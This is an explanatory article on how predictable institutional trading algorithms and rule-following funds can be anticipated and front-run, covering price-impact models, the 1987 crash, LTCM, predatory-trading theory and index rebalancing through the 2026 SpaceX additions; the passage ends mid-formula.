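# Reverse-engineering and front-running of predictable trading algorithms

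## How large orders are split up and what the pieces reveal

Pension funds, index funds and other large investors rarely buy or sell a big holding all at once. They spread the trades over hours, days or longer, either by following a published rule or by handing the order to a computer program. Other traders who work out the rule or program can predict the remaining orders. They can buy before a large buyer has finished and sell after its remaining purchases push up the price, or they can deliberately trigger the program's reactions. People loosely call all of this front-running, though the legal definition is narrower.

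Economists disagree about how much harm traders do by anticipating orders. Larry Harris called such traders "parasitic" in a 2003 treatise on market structure, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quoted the passage in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which asked for public comment. A more favorable view is that a firm expecting a large buyer often sells to that buyer, and that firms trading alongside a well-informed buyer bring the price to its proper level sooner.

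### The order book and the need to split

Most exchanges run an order book for each stock, a live list of offers to buy and sell. A limit order specifies a price and stays on the list until someone accepts it. A market order trades immediately with the best offers on the list. The bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the spread is the gap between them.

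Suppose sellers are offering 2,000 shares at $50.01 and 3,000 more at $50.02. A market order to buy 4,000 shares takes everything at the lower price and 2,000 shares at the higher one. The buyer pays $50.015 on average, and the new ask is $50.02. When an order moves the price against the trader who placed it, the move is called price impact. Some of it is mechanical, as in this example. The rest comes from other traders, who see steady buying, suspect the buyer knows something, and raise their prices.

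The best offer is usually large enough to fill a private investor's order, but far too small to fill a fund's. For a large US company, *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) estimates that a day's trading is roughly 0.1% of the company's market value, and that the orders waiting in the book at any instant are about 1% of that day's trading. A fund that wants 1% of the company therefore wants about a thousand times what is on offer, and needs at least about a thousand trades.

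The fund therefore splits the whole amount, called the parent order (or metaorder in some papers), into pieces called child orders. A parent order specifies very little. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) lists the stock, the direction, the time window and the quantity, and gives the example of selling 6,000 shares of one stock between 10:30 and 11:00. An execution algorithm determines the rest.

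*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) uses a large broker's records of 2.3 million parent orders in US stocks, placed by 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was worth $287,000, lasted 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, of which only 38 traded. Fewer than 0.4% of the child orders were market orders; the algorithms mostly posted limit orders, cancelled them and tried again. Even passive orders, which might never trade, revealed information to the market. Ten seconds after an algorithm submitted one, quotes had moved by an average of 0.84 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), compared with 2.03 after an aggressively priced order.

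Some orders are much larger. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, studied four big investors in Swedish shares. The investors' average order was $2.2 million, or 3.88% of a day's volume, and took 156 trades over a little more than four hours, which gave other traders time to detect it.

### Three common schedules and their traces

The simplest schedule is TWAP (time-weighted average price), which divides the order evenly over the time available. *Effective Trade Execution* (Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia, 2012) describes a trader who buys 10,000 shares by ordering 500 every 15 minutes for five hours. The paper notes that once observers spot the pattern, they have only the total size left to learn. TWAP is crude but still used. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) describes a version built into Hyperliquid,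 a cryptocurrency exchange, that sends a child order every 30 seconds.

Even a TWAP algorithm designed to trade cheaply can follow a predictable pattern. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) simulates a version that posts limit orders first. If fewer than 90% of those orders have filled after three quarters of a time window, it switches to market orders to catch up. Someone watching over time would see bursts of market orders near the end of each window.

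VWAP stands for volume-weighted average price, which is the total money traded in a stock divided by the number of shares traded. A VWAP schedule is designed to match that average by trading more when the market usually trades more. It relies on a forecast of the day's volume based on past volumes, which anyone can look up. Volume usually follows a U-shaped curve, with the most trading at the open and the close. In Apple shares, Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, measured 5.8 times as much volume in the quarter-hours near the open and close as in those at midday. The slices of a VWAP order therefore vary in size, but an observer with the same curve can divide each slice by the expected volume, which leaves a pattern nearly as regular as that of a TWAP order.

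A percentage-of-volume (POV) schedule reacts to the volume that actually appears instead of forecasting it, as *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) notes. At a 10% rate, the fund buys 10,000 shares for every 90,000 that others trade. Cesari and colleagues consider this harder to predict than TWAP or VWAP, but the fund doesn't know when it will finish, and the constant ratio can reveal the program. Outsiders can also make the program send more orders by trading more of the stock themselves.

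A fund that needs 300,000 shares can vary the timing and size of its orders, but it has to keep buying. This persistence in direction is large enough to show up in the market as a whole, where a purchase makes further purchases more likely for a long time afterwards. Vasaikar found that it faded slowly in the Apple data. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* attributes such persistence mainly to investors splitting their orders, and describes copycat trading as a poor explanation at longer horizons.

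### How far an order moves the price

Impact grows with the size of an order, but less than in proportion. The usual summary is the square-root rule:

$$I = c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

*I* is the average price move from the start of the parent order to its end, as a fraction of the price. *Q* is the number of shares in the order and *V* the number that trade in a day. *σ* is the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price move, and *c* is a constant not far from one. For a $50 stock with a volatility of 1.5%, a daily volume of 7.5 million shares and *c* equal to one, an order for 300,000 shares is 4% of the volume. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the price moves by 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, or 15 cents. Doubling the order raises the move to about 21 cents, rather than the 30 cents it would reach if the move were proportional to order size.

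The best evidence comes from Tokyo, where Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the exchange's complete order records from 2012 to 2019, with codes identifying individual trading desks. They estimated the exponent, which should be one half under the rule, for 2,299 stock samples. The average was 0.489, and *c* averaged 0.842. Simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one half also gave 0.489, so the small gap looks like an artefact of the estimation. They had to guess which orders belonged together, and treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one desk as a single parent order.

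Vasaikar did something similar without identity data, by grouping one-sided stretches of trading in the public Apple feed. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The data cover only one stock over nine months. Because a stretch of buying may mix several buyers, Vasaikar also reports a halved value of *c*, 0.34 instead of 0.69.

*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) says that the many theories of why the square-root law holds have produced no consensus. A recent attempt by Bonart to explain it starts from the fact that random price fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of trades, and assumes that an order's average impact is about as large as the fluctuation over its child orders. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the explanation rests mostly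 on this assumption. A price that moves at random fluctuates by that much even though its average change is zero.

The square-root rule describes the price's path during the order as well as its end point. When a tenth of the shares have traded, the price has already made about 32% of its eventual move, so a trader who starts trying to profit from the order then has missed more of the move than the share count suggests.

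After the last child order, the price usually moves partway back. The part of the move that fades is called temporary impact, and the rest is permanent impact (some authors, including Barone and Lillo, use "temporary" for the whole move at its peak). How much remains depends on why the fund was trading. An informed order is based on private knowledge or analysis of what the stock is worth. If it is a buy order, the price tends to stay higher because the stock was underpriced. An uninformed order has another motive, such as a need for cash or a fixed rule. Barone and Lillo cite earlier work by Waelbroeck and Gomes in which prices tended to drift back towards their starting level after uninformed orders.

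### Ways of trading on someone else's order

Order anticipation is the broad term for trading on a prediction of another trader's coming orders, however the prediction is made. The SEC's examples are software that recognises patterns in public data, and "pinging", which means sending orders to different venues to detect a large buyer or seller. Front-running, in law, is trading ahead of an order known through a position of trust, such as a broker's. Back-running, as modelled in *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020), is order anticipation based on past order flow. The trader infers from the first pieces of an order that more will follow, then trades in the same direction. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) defines predatory trading as trading that exploits or brings about other investors' need to reduce their positions. The same logic applies to investors who have to buy.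 Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others react to supply or demand that does not exist.

Van Kervel and Menkveld point out that a trader who joins a large buyer late makes money only if the buyer's order was informed, since otherwise the price falls back before the trader can sell. A predator can profit even if the price later falls back, because it buys early and sells to the large buyer while that buyer is still pushing the price up.

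### A worked example

A fund decides to buy 300,000 shares when the price is $50, using a TWAP with 30 slices of 10,000 shares. Each slice permanently raises the price by half a cent, and the fund pays the raised price, so the first slice costs $50.005 a share and the last $50.15. In total, the fund pays $23,250 more than the $15 million the shares would have cost at $50. This excess over the price at the time of the decision is the implementation shortfall, a measure Perold introduced in 1988. Excluding fees, it is 15.5 basis points here. Beason and Wahal found an average of 7.33 basis points, but this order is about fifty times the size of their average parent order.

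Now a rival recognises the pattern after slice 3. It buys 30,000 shares in three lots of 10,000, waits until slice 30, and sells them in three lots. Each purchase raises the price by the same half cent, and each sale lowers it by that amount.

| Step | Shares | First price | Last price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund buys, slices 1–3 | 30,000 | $50.005 | $50.015 | $50.010 |
| Rival buys | 30,000 | $50.020 | $50.030 | $50.025 |
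| Fund buys, slices 4–30 | 270,000 | $50.035 | $50.165 | $50.100 |
| Rival sells | 30,000 | $50.160 | $50.150 | $50.155 |

From slice 4 onward, the fund pays 1.5 cents more per share than it would have alone. On 270,000 shares that is $4,050, or 2.7 basis points. The rival makes 13 cents a share, or $3,900 in all, and the remaining $150 goes to other traders in the market. The price ends at $50.15, the same as it would have without the rival, so someone who compared only the starting and ending prices would see no sign of the rival's trading.

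The result depends heavily on the assumption that impact lasts. If each half-cent rise instead fades before the next trade, the fund pays $50.005 a share for every slice, which adds $1,500 to the cost of the whole order, and the rival adds nothing more. The rival buys at $50.005, sells at $49.995 and loses $300. The square-root path lies between these extremes. If the price still rises 15 cents in total but follows a square-root curve, the fund's own cost goes up to about $30,700 because the price climbs early. By the time the rival has seen three slices, the price has already risen 4.7 cents, compared with 1.5 cents in the example.

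The rival may also mistake a small order for a large one. If the three slices were the whole order, the rival buys 30,000 shares, no further buying pushes the price up, and it loses $150 when it sells. Each further slice from the fund improves the rival's result by $150, so it breaks even after one more, or after three if it has to cross a one-cent spread on the round trip. The loss from a false alarm in this example is small compared with the possible gain of $3,900, which helps explain why a guess can be worth acting on well before it is certain. In practice, a false alarm can cost more, because the price may fall for unrelated reasons while the rival holds the shares.

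Finally, the example assumes only one rival. If a second rival bought another 30,000 shares straight after the first, and both waited until slice 30 to sell, the fund's extra cost would double to $8,100. But they might well sell sooner, because each does better by selling before the other. A rival that sells early removes its upward pressure on the price while the fund still has shares to buy. If the single rival in the example sold after slice 20, the fund's extra cost would drop from $4,050 to $2,550.

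## Two theories of a trader whose plans are known, 1987–2007

The rival in the worked example had to infer the fund's plan from its first few trades, but by 1987 some of the largest investors in the United States were following rules that let outsiders compute their trades in advance. Economists drew opposite lessons from what happened to these investors. Some argued that an investor with a predictable order should announce it so that buyers could prepare, while others argued that rivals would use the announcement to sell first.

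### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

A pension fund can limit its losses on shares by buying a put option, a contract that lets it sell at a fixed price, called the strike. Exchange-traded puts in the 1980s were too small and short-lived for the biggest funds, so many turned to a substitute called portfolio insurance. The fund sold stock-index futures, which gain value when the index falls, and kept adjusting the amount so that its whole position behaved as if it owned a put. Option theory supplies the amount. Leaving out interest and dividends, the fraction *h* of the portfolio to hedge is

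$$h = 1 - N(d), \qquad d = \frac{\ln(P/K) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

*P* is the index level, *K* the strike, *T* the years left, *σ* the annual volatility and *N* the cumulative normal distribution. With a strike of 90, a year left and volatility of 15%, the fund hedges 22% of its shares when the index is at 100, 47% at 90 and 76% at 80. A fall from 100 to 90 therefore obliges it to sell futures against another quarter of its portfolio, whatever its managers think shares are worth. Anyone who knows the strike and the expiry date can work out the next sale.

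The official inquiry, a presidential task force chaired by Nicholas Brady, reported in 1988 that such programs covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. Prices had dropped about 10% in the three days before Monday, October 19, 1987. The task force estimated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by that point and that the insurers had made less than $4 billion, leaving more than $8 billion overdue when the market opened on Monday. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

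In a passage that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, the task force wrote that the insurers' selling, "and the prospect of further selling by them", encouraged aggressive institutions to sell in anticipation. These were mostly hedge funds, money managers and investment banks, with a few pension and endowment funds. Their sales lowered prices further, which made the insurers' formulas call for more selling.

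Sanford Grossman, an economist who wrote about the programs at the time, was more concerned with the traders who did not know. If funds had bought real puts, the price of puts would have risen, and everyone could have seen how many investors wanted protection. Other traders can't see this when funds follow a formula in private. On this account, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen also adopt, long-term investors underestimated how much of the selling was mechanical. They thought the sellers had bad news, so they stayed out of the market.

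The two explanations are compatible, because a small group knew enough to sell first while the far larger group of potential buyers knew too little to buy. But the explanations point to different remedies, since a fund could try to hide its plans from the sellers or reveal them to the potential buyers.

### The case for announcing the order

Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, the firm that had developed portfolio insurance, proposed that investors announce the size and time of an order before carrying it out, a practice known as sunshine trading. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) modelled a market in which some investors did this and others did not. The announcers in their model are liquidity traders, whose orders are not based on private information.

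Announcing helps because dealers normally cannot tell an informed order from an uninformed one. They lose money to informed traders and recover it by moving the price against everybody. A simpler model that Albert Kyle published in 1985 shows the size of the effect. One informed trader hides among uninformed ones, dealers see only the total, and each share of net buying raises the price by

$$k = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

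Here *σ_v* is the typical size of the informed trader's advantage, in dollars per share, and *σ_u* is the typical size of the net uninformed order. If *σ_v* is $1 and *σ_u* is 100,000 shares, net buying of 10,000 shares raises the price by 5 cents.

Now suppose the uninformed orders come from two equal and independent groups, and one group starts announcing its orders. Dealers know that these orders carry no information, so they don't move the price in response, and the group's impact cost drops to zero. Only half the uninformed variance remains in the unexplained flow, so *σ_u* falls to about 71,000 shares. The same 10,000 shares from the silent group now move the price by 7.1 cents, and that group pays 41% more than before. Together the two groups pay 29% less, at the expense of the informed trader, who has fewer orders to hide among.

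Dealers in Kyle's model will hold any quantity at a fair price, but real dealers want a discount for the risk of carrying a large position. Announcing a trade can reduce that discount by giving more buyers time to raise money and enter the market. Admati and Pfleiderer call this second effect the coordination of supply and demand for liquidity. It may also help people who trade at the same time without announcing. They conclude that announcers typically pay less, but that other traders may end up better or worse off.

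All this depends on buyers believing the announcement. A fund that has discovered bad news about a company would want to present its sale as routine, and once a few funds had done so, buyers would demand the usual discount from everyone. An investor could also announce a large sale, wait for the price to drop, and buy. So outsiders need some way to check why the investor is trading, and the investor must be bound to go through with the order. A portfolio insurer could meet the first condition because its formula responds only to prices, but a fund that picks stocks could not. Admati and Pfleiderer assume that the announcers are uninformed and that buyers already believe this.

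Some modern evidence supports the idea that openness attracts buyers. Barone and Lillo found that visible TWAP programs on Hyperliquid drew more orders on the side that absorbs them, especially when the announced order was large.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The opposite fear became prominent in 1998. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet that price gaps between similar securities would close. After Russia defaulted in August, many of the gaps widened instead, and the fund lost most of its capital. It seemed likely that LTCM would have to sell its holdings, and the banks that lent to it and traded with it knew a good deal about what it owned.

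*Business Week* later wrote that Goldman Sachs and other trading partners of LTCM had sold the same assets, which drove prices down faster. Goldman acknowledged selling but said it had acted honorably and had no confidential information. John Meriwether, who ran LTCM, repeated a colleague's comparison with hurricane insurance. Selling more hurricane insurance does not make a hurricane more likely, but in financial markets the people who know who sold the insurance can cause the event it covers.

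Most of this evidence comes from interested parties quoted in the press. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite a study by Fang Cai, which found that floor traders in Chicago had exploited knowledge of LTCM's short positions in Treasury bond futures. Cai's evidence is stronger, but it covers only one of the fund's markets. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which 14 financial institutions put $3.6 billion into the fund. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that a forced sale could have caused large losses even for firms with no direct dealings with LTCM.

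### Why a rival sells first and buys back later

Brunnermeier and Pedersen built a model of such an episode. A few large traders hold the same asset. Everyone else is a long-term investor who buys more when the price is lower but does not try to predict where it will go next. The price is

$$p = \mu - \lambda(S - X)$$

where *μ* is what the asset will eventually be worth on average, *S* is the total number of shares and *X* is the number that the large traders hold between them. Long-term investors hold the remaining *S* − *X* and want a bigger discount the more they have to hold. Each share that a large trader sells lowers the price by *λ*, and each share it buys raises the price by the same amount.

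The large traders face two limits. Each has limited capital, so it can hold at most a fixed number of shares; otherwise they would keep buying until the discount disappeared. Together, they can also trade only so many shares per unit of time before they incur a steep extra cost. This second limit stretches a forced sale over a period in which a rival can also trade. When Brunnermeier and Pedersen replace continuous trading with a single auction at the start of the crisis, the predators no longer sell.

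Their numerical example has 40 shares, a *λ* of 1 and an eventual value of 140. Two large traders hold 8 shares each and may each hold up to 10. One has to sell everything, and the other knows it.

| Stage | Forced seller holds | Predator holds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| Both have sold | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Predator has bought back | 0 | 10 | 110 |

The predator wants the asset and ends up with more of it than it had at the start. But it begins by selling, because it knows that its victim's sales will push the price lower. Ideally it would sell before the victim does, but both can trade equally fast, so they sell at the same time. The price overshoots, falling to 100 before it settles at 110.

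The predator knows the price will reach 110 but keeps selling below that because it can buy the shares back for less. It sells its last share at an average of 101, while the victim is still selling, and buys it back at an average of 100.50 once the victim has finished, which leaves it half a point better off than if it had held the share.

The forced seller receives 864 for its 8 shares. If it had sold in secret and the predator had not traded, the price would have fallen only to 108 and the seller would have received 896. The difference of 32 equals the predator's gain. Long-term investors break even because they buy as the price falls and sell at the same prices as it recovers. The predator's own effect on the price also cancels out, so its profit comes entirely from the forced seller's effect, which is how Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predation from price manipulation.

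### More predators and more spare money

When several predators compete, they stop selling and start buying while the forced sale is still going on, because each wants to rebuild its position before the others push the price back up. Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate this by dividing the same total holdings among 3, 9 and 27 traders, a third of them in distress each time. The revenue column below follows from their formulas.

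| In distress | Predators | Lowest price | Final price | Forced sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110.00 | 113.33 | 598.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 112.50 | 113.33 | 603.8 |
| 9 | 18 | 113.08 | 113.33 | 605.1 |

A secret sale of the same shares would have brought in 604.4. The sellers receive less than that when 2 or 6 predators know their plans, but slightly more when 18 do, even though all 18 begin by selling against them.

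That reversal requires predators that can still buy more shares. In this example, the traders start with 16 shares between them and can hold up to 20. If they had started nearer that limit, the forced sellers would have done worse than in a secret sale, however many predators there were. If they had started with much less, the predators would not have sold, because each would have rushed to buy before the others. Brunnermeier and Pedersen say that announcing a sale benefits the seller in this last situation, so their model includes sunshine trading as a special case.

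They doubt that this is common. Traders in the model invest nearly all their money, because money held back for someone else's emergency earns nothing in the meantime. With ten traders and a 5% chance that one of them gets into trouble, each fills 99.5% of its limit. The others would provide support from the start only if they had filled less than 89%.

### Causing the forced sale

So far, outside events have forced the victim to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen then assume that a trader must sell its holdings if its wealth falls below a certain level, as happens when lenders demand more collateral. Under this assumption, a predator can cause the forced sale as well as exploit it.

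Adapting the two-trader example shows the gain. Suppose neither trader is in trouble, but one of them will have to sell everything if the price touches 112. The other sells 4 shares, which takes the price from 116 to 112. It then sells another 8 alongside its victim, which takes the price to 96 and leaves it briefly short 4 shares. Finally, it buys 14 as the price recovers to 110. It finishes with 10 shares, two more than it started with, at a net cost of 154. Buying two shares without the attack would have cost at least 234. If the victim had somehow avoided selling at 112, the attacker could have bought back its 4 shares at the prices it sold them for, losing only fees and the spread.

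When several traders are weakened, each needs more wealth to survive if the market expects more failures, because there will be more forced selling and fewer predators competing to buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a case in which one trader's loss brings down three others, all of whom would have survived if everyone had expected only the first to fail. They interpret the 1987 crash similarly, and advise large investors to keep their risk rules confidential and flexible.

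The model's most questionable assumption is that long-term investors do not buy at 100 when the price will soon be 110, because they lack the information or skill to predict the rebound. If some of them recognised a forced sale, they would buy and the overshoot would shrink. Brunnermeier and Pedersen accept that public disclosure might have this effect, and they recommend that any information that gets out reach as many traders as possible. They still see predation as an argument against very strict disclosure rules, and say the risk is smaller when a fund reveals its positions late or describes its portfolio only in general terms.

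### Cooperation that breaks down

Severe shortages of liquidity are rare, even though forced sales should usually go badly if predation is profitable. Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (2007), cite earlier work that found only 14 months of low liquidity across the US stock market between 1962 and 1999. Their explanation is that large traders usually spare one another because any of them may be the next to need help.

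On August 2, 2004, for example, Citigroup sold 11 billion euros of government bonds in the European market within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some of them back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades were not illegal, but rivals complained that Citigroup had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market.

Such an agreement needs something to preserve. In the Brunnermeier–Pedersen model the predator gains exactly what its victim loses, so the large traders as a group have no reason to refrain. Carlin and colleagues replace the speed cap with a cost that rises with speed:

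$$P = U + \gamma X + \eta Y$$

*U* is the value of expected future dividends, *X* is the large traders' total holding and *Y* is the rate at which they are buying. The constant *γ* measures permanent impact and *η* measures temporary impact, which vanishes when trading stops. (The paper writes *λ* for *η*.)

A lone seller with a deadline does best by selling at a constant rate, much like a TWAP. When a predator knows about the sale, both sell heavily at first, which traders call racing. Towards the deadline the predator switches to buying, which traders call fading, while the seller sells the rest. Trading quickly costs both of them money through temporary price impact. The predator therefore keeps between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, and the rest goes to the investors on the other side of their trades. When temporary impact is negligible compared with permanent impact,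 the predator raises the seller's impact cost by two-thirds and keeps half of the increase.

Two traders who meet repeatedly can avoid this waste by leaving each other alone, provided they care enough about the future and run similar risks of distress. The risks must be similar because a trader who almost never needs help has little reason to give it. If distress is rare, the safer trader's chance of distress must be at least half the other's in the most favourable markets and at least four-fifths in the least favourable.

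Cooperation breaks down when a forced sale is large enough, because a predator's profit grows with the square of the sale's size and eventually exceeds the value of the other trader's goodwill. Carlin and colleagues describe an understanding in which traders spare each other up to a certain size, prey on anything bigger, and then go back to cooperating. If sale sizes follow a normal distribution and cooperation is only just sustainable, the limit is 1.37 standard deviations, which leaves about one sale in six open to predation. Cooperation is easier to maintain when the same traders meet in several markets, but when it fails, it fails in all of them at once.

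This would explain long calm periods and sudden crises, though Carlin and colleagues did not test it. They predict both the smoothest trading and the sharpest breakdowns in securities where permanent impact is high relative to temporary impact, and note that nobody had yet sorted securities by this ratio.

The arrangement offers less to a pension fund outside the circle. In the model, outsiders can trade alone and suffer predation, or become clients of the large traders and pay for protection. They would be willing to pay up to the full cost of predation. An outside fund may therefore see a calm market with a wide spread while still paying because of the threat of predation.

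### When a known order is cheaper

Schoeneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, put both theories into one framework. A seller has a short deadline, and competitors who know about the sale can go on trading after it. Whether they support the seller or prey on it depends on the market's liquidity, how many of them there are and how long they can trade. The seller should announce the sale if competitors will support it, and keep the sale quiet, which Schoeneborn and Schied call stealth trading, if they will prey on it.

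A calculation shows why the type of price impact matters. A fund sells 100,000 shares at a steady pace over an hour. Its selling alone would lower the price by 10 cents by the end of the hour. One rival knows about the sale and can trade during that hour and the hour after it.

| Type of impact | What the rival does | Rival's profit | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes when trading stops | Buys 25,000 shares during the sale, resells them over the next hour | $1,250 | Saves $2,500 |
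| Permanent | Sells 25,000 shares during the sale, buys them back afterwards | $1,250 | Loses $1,250 |

When impact vanishes at once, the price is 10 cents too low throughout the sale and then recovers. A rival profits by buying shares during the sale and selling them in the quiet hour afterward, and its purchases reduce the discount to 7.5 cents. When impact is permanent, the price does not recover, so buying during the sale earns nothing. The rival instead profits by selling while the fund is still driving the price down.

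Having more rivals helps the fund in both cases. If the price impact is temporary, four competing rivals would buy a total of 40,000 shares and cut the discount to 6 cents. If the impact lasts, the rivals race one another to buy back, as in the table of 2, 6 and 18 predators. The fund may then do better than if it had kept its plans secret, provided the rivals have enough spare money.

The effect of the rivals' holding period depends on whether price impact fades or is permanent. With fading impact, a longer period helps the fund. A single rival with three hours to resell would buy 37,500 shares and bring the discount down to 6.25 cents. If it had to close its position by the fund's deadline, it could not carry any shares into the quiet period. Carlin and colleagues find racing and fading under that constraint. With permanent impact, extra time mainly lets a predator wait until the fund has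 finished before buying back.

An announced order is therefore likely to be cheaper when its impact fades quickly and many rivals with spare money can hold the shares past the deadline. It is likely to be more expensive when the impact lasts and only a few rivals know, or when those who know have little room to buy. Economists later tested these predictions on oil funds that trade on published dates. A fund can use past trades to estimate how quickly its impact fades, but the estimate for one stock may not hold for another. Carlin and colleagues cite estimates by Huang and Stoll in which the ratio of permanent to temporary impact ranged from 0.02 to 0.22 even among large, heavily traded stocks.

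## Index, commodity and pension funds that trade by published rules, 1990s–2026

Portfolio insurance lost most of its customers after 1987, but index funds grew into a far larger group of investors with predictable orders. An index fund holds the stocks on a published list, such as the S&P 500, in the list's proportions. When the index provider changes the list, every fund that follows it has to make the same trade at about the same time. Arnott and Wu (2026), in *The Active Side of Indexing*, put the money directly tracking the S&P 500 at $13 trillion in December 2024, more than a quarter of the value of the companies in the index. Commodity and pension funds that follow fixed rules also make trades that others can predict.

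### Why index funds buy at the close

Index providers calculate the daily value of an index from closing prices. If a stock joins after Friday's close, the index's return includes that stock from Friday's closing price onwards. A fund that pays this price earns what the index earns. A fund that buys on Wednesday might do better or worse, and the gap between its return and the index's is called tracking error. Clients judge index managers largely by the size of this gap, so most managers buy in the closing auction, where the exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price.

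Suppose a stock trades at $50 when the index provider announces that it will join the index. Other traders buy it, and it closes at $53 on the day index funds have to buy. A fund that puts 1% of its money into the stock gets about 6% fewer shares than at $50. If the price then falls back to $50, the fund loses 5.7 basis points of its total value. But the index also added the stock at $53 and loses the same amount, so the manager's tracking error is zero. The loss doesn't appear in the fund's fee or in its performance against the index.

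This cost used to be more visible. Until October 1989, Standard & Poor's announced changes to its index after the market closed and applied them at that day's closing price. Funds couldn't buy until the next day, usually at a higher price, and they fell behind the index by the difference. Providers now announce most changes days or weeks ahead. That lets a fund buy at the closing price the index uses, but it gives everyone else time to buy first, which is generally lawful when the information is public.

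### How the price effect shrank and came back

Stocks joining the S&P 500 between 1990 and 2002 rose an average of 8.8% more than the market's movement would explain, from five days before the change to one day after it. About 4% reversed over the next month, according to earlier research cited in *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025). The reversal looks like the end of temporary pressure from the funds' buying, but the lasting gain is harder to interpret because joining the index may also make a company's shares easier to trade.

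Arnott and Wu cite a study by Greenwood and Sammon in which the average price effect of joining the S&P 500 fell from about 7.4% in the 1990s to 0.3% between 2010 and 2020, even though index funds grew enormously. The effect shrank partly because more traders learned to buy early and have shares ready for the funds. Many new members also came from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index were selling the shares that S&P 500 funds needed. Arnott and Wu report that the effects of both additions and deletions have returned strongly in the 2020s.

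Estimates of the yearly cost vary widely. A 2006 study by Chen, Noronha and Singal found that S&P 500 investors lost about 4 basis points a year, while Arnott and two colleagues put the figure at 25 basis points for 1989 to 2017. On $13 trillion, these losses would be about $5 billion and $33 billion a year. Arnott founded Research Affiliates, which designs alternative indexes, so he has a commercial interest in the higher number.

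### SpaceX joins the indexes

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a price that made it one of the largest US companies. Under the old rules, it would have waited months to enter the main indexes. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that sells futures on all three indexes below, compared how the index providers responded.

| Index | Earlier rule | Rule in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Wait of up to a year; at least 10% of shares open to public trading | Very large companies join after 15 trading days; no minimum |
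| Russell 1000 | Wait for the next quarterly review; at least 5% open to public trading | Very large companies can qualify after 5 trading days; the 5% rule can be waived |
| S&P 500 | Wait of 12 months; profits required; at least 10% open to public trading | No change |

Only about 4.3% of SpaceX's shares were open to public trading (the float). Nasdaq normally bases a company's weight on its float, but it allowed companies with a small float to be weighted at up to three times that amount. If funds tracking the index own 1.5% of the float of every other member, they therefore need 4.5% of SpaceX's float.

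The Russell funds bought first, needing more than $4 billion of SpaceX shares on Friday, June 26, according to an analyst quoted by Randewich in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*. About $19 billion of the shares traded that day, almost half of it in the final minutes, yet the price rose only 0.15%, so there were plenty of shares for sale. Nasdaq (2026) then announced that SpaceX would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opened on July 7, so funds tracking that index had to buy around the close on July 6. J.P. Morgan expected them to need $4.3 billion of shares. Together, the two purchases come to about 8% of the roughly $100 billion float, much less than the 24% that Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast before the listing.

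Hedge funds profited heavily from index changes that quarter. Hedgeweek's *Index rebalancing trade delivers bumper profits for hedge funds* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, puts the gain of two teams at Millennium Management at around $3.7 billion in a month. Most of this gain probably came from trades other than SpaceX, though headlines linked such profits to the company. Zhao Ying (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, dates the gain to June, before the Nasdaq-100 funds bought SpaceX shares. The gain is also nearly as large as those funds' entire $4.3 billion purchase. Index changes of all kinds generated about $1.3 trillion of trading in the second quarter, roughly twice the average quarter of 2025, and the teams could have profited from any of them.

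Buying SpaceX to sell to the Russell funds was also risky. The stock reached $225.64 on June 16 and closed at $153.23 on June 26, so a trader who bought near the peak lost almost a third of their money. Hedging against a fall in the whole market does little to protect traders from a fall in one company's stock.

The same Millennium teams had lost about $900 million by early March 2025, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Millennium loses US$900m on strategy roiled by market chaos, Bloomberg reports*. *Rough Patch for Millennium Management* (2025) describes further losses of hundreds of millions of dollars that November. The strategy usually relies on heavy borrowing, which magnifies both gains and losses. Rivals including Citadel and ExodusPoint had already cut back after weak results. When traders leave, fewer shares are held ready to sell to the index funds, and the remaining traders can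 charge more for them. That would help explain the high profits in 2026, although nobody has published the figures needed to test it.

### A model of one fund and one trader

Tasitsiomi models this contest with one index fund and one trader. The fund needs *D* shares by the close on day 10. The trader starts buying after the announcement and sells everything to the fund at that close. While they are buying, each pays

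$$P = S_0 + \gamma(x+y) + \eta(\dot{x}+\dot{y}) + \varepsilon$$

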